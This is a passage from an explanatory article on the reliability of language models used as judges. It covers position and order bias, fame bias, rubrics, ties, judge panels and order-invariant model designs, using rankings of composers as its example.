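3. It uses the human comparisons to adjust the consensus, and sets the weight of the models' verdicts by estimating how well each possible weight would predict human choices left out of the calculation.

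The models help most when there are few human comparisons. Ranking 20 candidates from human choices alone means estimating 19 separate gaps. If the models' consensus is roughly right, the human choices only have to determine how far to stretch or compress it, which is one number. For N candidates and n human comparisons, the expected errors are approximately:

human choices alone: (N − 1) / (2n)

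consensus adjusted to human choices: 1 / (2n) + misfit

The misfit is the extra error in predicting human choices that remains after the best possible adjustment of the consensus. With 20 candidates and 100 human comparisons, the error is 0.095 without the consensus and 0.005 plus the misfit with it, so the consensus helps if its misfit is below 0.09. With 1,000 comparisons, the misfit has to be below 0.009. Collecting more human choices reduces the other errors but not the misfit, so the method can give human choices more weight as they accumulate.

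Cai and colleagues tested correcting for position with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. In one test, they kept almost every pair in only one order and added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Rankings that ignored position became less accurate, while those that corrected for it remained stable.

On Chatbot Arena, which had 20 candidates, the method produced rankings close to the human ranking even with few human comparisons. Human comparisons alone didn't reliably produce a complete set of scores until there were 800, because Bradley–Terry can't give a finite score to a candidate that has won or lost every comparison. With 800 or more, a simpler way of combining human and model judgments did about as well, and at 3,200 it did slightly better.

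In a ranking of composers, the result would depend on whose votes the tester collected. Votes from composers and votes from concertgoers could shift the same model consensus in different directions, particularly for someone like Stravinsky.

### Biases that every version shares

Pooling differently worded prompts can cancel only biases that change direction between versions of the question, as the lean towards the first option did. If a judge favours the more famous composer in every wording and in both orders, averaging will not reduce that bias. Columbia Business School's press release on Brucks and Toubia's experiments described pooling more broadly, as a way to "cancel out bias".

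Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't reveal a bias of this kind. Applied to fame, their model says:

apparent score = greatness + (fame bias × fame)

Suppose Mozart has a fame of 1 and an apparent score of 1.5, while Telemann has a fame of 0 and an apparent score of 0.5. The judge may have no fame bias and rate Mozart 1 point greater, or it may rate them equally great and add 1 point for Mozart's fame. Both explanations predict the same verdicts in every comparison, so asking more questions can't separate them. A tester can measure position bias by swapping the order of the names, but can't change how famous Mozart is.

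Xu and colleagues confirmed this with 48 sets of real verdicts. With 26 times as many comparisons, they learned nothing more about the size of the bias. A program can still produce a "corrected" ranking, but only by assuming how much of the apparent score comes from bias.

When the candidates are texts, a tester can avoid the problem by presenting the same content in different forms. GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer padded with empty elaboration to a plain answer with the same content. Including both forms in the comparisons lets the tester estimate the bias and subtract it, but a tester can't vary a person's fame, such as Mozart's, in this way.

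Another solution is to check the correction against ten or more trusted labels, but greatness has none.

Correcting for fame as if it had nothing to do with greatness could make the ranking worse. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, correcting for a feature helped only when its correlation with quality was below a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Above that threshold, the correction removed more real quality than bias. If composers are often famous because they wrote great music, subtracting the effect of fame would unfairly lower Bach and Mozart.

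## Stating criteria, allowing ties, adding judges and retraining

A tester can settle how a judge interprets "greatest" by stating the criteria in the question and giving each one a weight. Averaging and position corrections can't do this because they leave the question unchanged.

### Splitting "greatest" into criteria

Suppose a judge rates Bach and Mozart from 0 to 10 on craft, influence and range, meaning how many kinds of music they mastered. The scores here are invented, and the last two columns give totals under different weights for the three criteria:

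| | Craft | Influence | Range | Weights 40%, 40%, 20% | Weights 30%, 30%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Mozart | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Bach's first total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.8. Doubling the weight of range puts Mozart first, with the scores unchanged. If craft and influence always count equally, the two composers tie when range has about 27% of the weight. If that figure is reported, readers with other priorities can see which composer they would favour. A composer who scores higher on every criterion wins under any weights.

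Stating the criteria would have helped in the dispute over presidents and antisemitism, where the chatbots seemed to be judging different things. But stating criteria doesn't make scores stable. In the 880-item benchmark, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), changing the instruction reduced agreement more for ratings from 1 to 5 than for any other kind of answer.

Comparing candidates on one criterion at a time can also make their order matter more. Zarei and colleagues had their judges compare summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. When the judges had to pick a winner without first writing an assessment, their choices differed between the two orders more often in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, the rate of disagreement rose from 28.0% to 73.8%.

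Adding written assessments and an "equal" option reduced median disagreement to 4.0% for fluency, but it was still 42.7% for informativeness. Judges often called two summaries equally fluent, but to compare informativeness they had to decide which facts mattered. Comparing composers' influence may be hard for the same reason.

### Replacing "most famous" with a probability

Sometimes a tester can replace a vague word with a quantity. The blog post *Who is the most famous person in history?* (2026) defines fame as the chance that a randomly chosen person from human history would have recognized the name at some point in their life. The writer estimated it in four steps:

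1. Generate 100,000 lives, with birth years, birthplaces, sexes and ages at death based on historical population data.
2. Rule out impossible cases, such as people who died before the famous person became known.
3. For 2,355 of the lives, ask GPT-5.2 how likely that person was to have recognized various historical figures, from a list of 93.
4. Weight the answers so that they represent all 100,000 lives.

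The Buddha came first at 21.9%, ahead of Jesus at 21.5%. When fame was measured only among people alive today, Jesus came first at 85.7% and the Buddha, at 66.1%, was outside the top 15. A ranking of the "most famous" people therefore still has to specify the population in which fame is measured.

These figures also show why equal weights may not give two criteria equal influence. Jesus leads the Buddha by 19.6 points among living people but trails by only 0.5 points among everyone who has ever lived. If a tester averaged the two percentages, the figure for living people would decide the result, and the Buddha would lead only if the all-time figure had about 98% of the weight. Dividing each set of scores by its spread across the candidates before applying the weights reduces this problem.

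The new question is easier to answer than the original because each estimate is about what one person probably knows. A woman born in rural Tamil Nadu in 1700, for example, had almost certainly never heard of Shakespeare. Some estimates can also be checked. GPT-5.2's answers imply that 74.3% of living people recognize Donald Trump and 73.9% recognize Vladimir Putin. The writer's estimates, based on a Gallup survey of 61 countries, were 71% and 69%.

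First place remains uncertain. Jesus would overtake the Buddha if past populations were at the low end of current estimates, or if GPT-5.2's estimates of the odds of recognition are about 15% too high. The stated margin of 0.2 points covers only the error from sampling lives. Defining the criterion precisely also doesn't make it the right one, and few people would accept name recognition as a definition of greatness.

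### The order of the scoring scale

A tester may try to make ratings more consistent by using a rubric, a list of what each score means. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that a rubric turns rating into a multiple-choice question, so position bias can return even when there is only one candidate.

In one study, researchers gave six open models five-point rubrics with the scores listed in ten different orders. Every score appeared twice in each position, so a judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On one set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the last score 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias.

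When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found that order significantly affected scores for 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion they tested. At most, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Such shifts can change which response ranks first. The researchers ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by average score over the ten orders and once by average score over ten repeats of the usual order. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Bias can't fully explain this, because the figure was 21% to 38% for GPT-OSS-120B. Ties may account for some of the changes. At temperature 0, a judge nearly always gives the same whole-number score when one order is repeated, so several responses can share the top score, while averaging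 over different orders separates them.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores removed only 1% of the bias, and showing them worked examples for both ends of the scale removed 34%. Averaging over different orders was more useful. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%, while repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. A tester who rates composers with a rubric should therefore shuffle the scores, and either shuffle the criteria too or ask about each one in a separate conversation.

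### Letting the judge answer "equal"

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) allows ties by offering judges a "no preference" option, on the grounds that forcing a choice between equally good candidates adds noise.

People tend to declare ties when the options are close. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), voters on Chatbot Arena declared a tie in 11.4% of comparisons between a typical pair of models, and in 21.1% when the models were closely matched. Model judges do this too, but less strongly. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, pairs of summaries that a judge called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 when it named a winner both times. But allowing ties didn't by itself reliably make the judges' overall verdicts more consistent between the two orders.

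A tie can also hide a real difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied judges that favoured answers with citations. On one set of questions, when two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with added citations 85.8% of the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed the preference, and the judges correctly answered "tie".

The researchers then tried 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one without citations had more complete reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred that answer in 91 pairs. Under instructions to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer 71.5% of the time and answered "tie" in the rest. Under the strictest instructions, which required ties, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time. The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones, so a test using only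 obvious errors would have missed the drop in preference for more complete reasoning.

The solution that worked best removed the citation formatting before comparing the answers but kept a record of how complete the reasoning was. All three main judges then chose the better answer at least 97% of the time. This cost more than five times as much as a single comparison. The removal step also noted missing reasoning, so it did part of the judging.

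When a model rates responses separately, ties also lose information. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. For 3,662 tied pairs in which the reference data favoured one response, the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare the two directly. It named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time.

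How a tester counts ties changes the result. If a judge answers "Bach" 50 times, "Mozart" 30 times and "equal" 20 times, Bach has 62.5% of the wins when the tester drops the ties, and 60% when each tie counts as half a win. Reporting all three counts is clearer. No reference data can show whether "equal" is the right answer for Bach and Mozart, but a tester can ask the question with and without that option. If a judge usually answers "equal" but picks Bach whichever name comes first when it has to choose, it has a consistent preference that didn't show when ties were allowed.

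### Advice to judge carefully

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general advice reduces a different order effect, that of the order of evidence. It used six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either only after both passages or after each one. The human ratings come from an earlier experiment with legal professionals and other adults.

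| Judge | Rating after the first passage? | Final rating, incriminating passage first | Final rating, incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

The last passage had more influence on both people and models. GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to the order than GPT-4o. The extra rating increased the effect in every case and raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders. A judge's first score may affect its later ones, which is another reason to ask about each criterion in a new conversation.

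The researchers tried three changes to the instructions: telling the model that it was an impartial legal expert, telling it to reason carefully, and telling it to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. Telling the model to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. The order effect remained under every prompt.

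More specific warnings about order have worked no better. GPT-4 still favored the first option when Brucks and Toubia told it that the order was random, and a similar instruction had no effect on the rubric judges. The instructions about citations did work, perhaps because a citation is a visible feature that a judge can disregard. A tester can't assume that a warning has worked without repeating the swap test.

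### Counting a panel's effective votes

Adding judges should help if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far this holds for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli recorded where each model was wrong and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors. The average correlation (φ) was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

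The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's. If each judge's error has a variance *v*, the average of *k* correlated judges has a variance of v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. The average of *n* independent judges has a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Five judges would give about 1.95. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make less similar mistakes.

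If models' votes about composers were equally correlated, a 7–2 vote for Bach would be much weaker evidence than the same vote from nine independent judges. For an evenly divided question, the standard error of the vote share would be about 34 percentage points rather than 17.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member, Qwen3 32B, on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

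Choosing models from different companies helped little. Models' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models reasoned in writing, their errors became more alike and the number of effective votes fell to 1.94. More sophisticated ways to combine votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, with one exception. That method was unstable: it closed more of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. On a test that compared responses in pairs, the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

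A panel can still be useful, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on the main test, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly chosen model would on average. Questions about greatness have no right answers, so a panel's main benefit there may be avoiding an unusually bad judge.

Judges on a panel can also share a position bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), swapping the order of the candidates changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the judges chose the first candidate 77.8% of the time. Each judge therefore needs to see both orders.

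### Building a model that ignores order

A developer can also change the model itself. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026), Liu, Go and colleagues compared eight methods on small models that pick one option from a list without generating any text. These models are fast and cheap to run, and other software often acts on their choices without human review.

The order of the options can severely affect a model's accuracy when the list is long. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. For OpenAI's Decisions API, worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of average accuracy with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151.

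To compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 890,000 examples and applied each method to the same design. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, customer requests and web tasks. The table shows average accuracy and how many percentage points lower the worst case was:

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.9% | 10.4 |
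| Correcting for the model's preferred positions | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| Training twice on the data, in new orders | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Training four times on the data, in new orders | 67.7% | 9.5 |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Processing each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, without retraining | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, with retraining | 67.9% | 0 |

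Correcting for preferred positions failed, probably because the effect of order varied from question to question. A single position correction may therefore be unreliable for long lists.

Training on shuffled lists helped only slightly, and four rounds of it lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 59.5% to 57.1%. Shuffling did have some benefit, since four rounds of training with the options in a fixed order increased the worst-case drop to 14.2 points. Repeating the training data seems to have made the model more sensitive to order, which cancelled much of the benefit of shuffling.

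Normally, a model reads a list from start to finish, so its internal representation of the second option can depend on the first. Tree attention prevents this by making each option a separate branch. The model can use the question while processing Mozart, but not the entry for Bach, and both names have the same position number. Only the final step, which chooses between the options, uses all the branches. Changing the order of the list therefore can't change the answer.

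The retrained version matched the original model's average accuracy, although each training step took about 20% longer. Without retraining, the method lowered average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. It needs only one pass through the model for each question, whereas averaging over eight orders needs eight. Processing the options without the question also removed the order effect but lowered accuracy, especially on questions that asked which option was *not* true.

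Liu and colleagues used one family of base models and questions with known answers. Their method applies to models that choose without writing out their reasoning. A judge that writes a comparison of Bach and Mozart before choosing has to mention one of them first, and that order could still influence its verdict. The method also leaves any preference for famous names in place. People who use an ordinary chatbot can't apply it, so they still have to ask in both orders.
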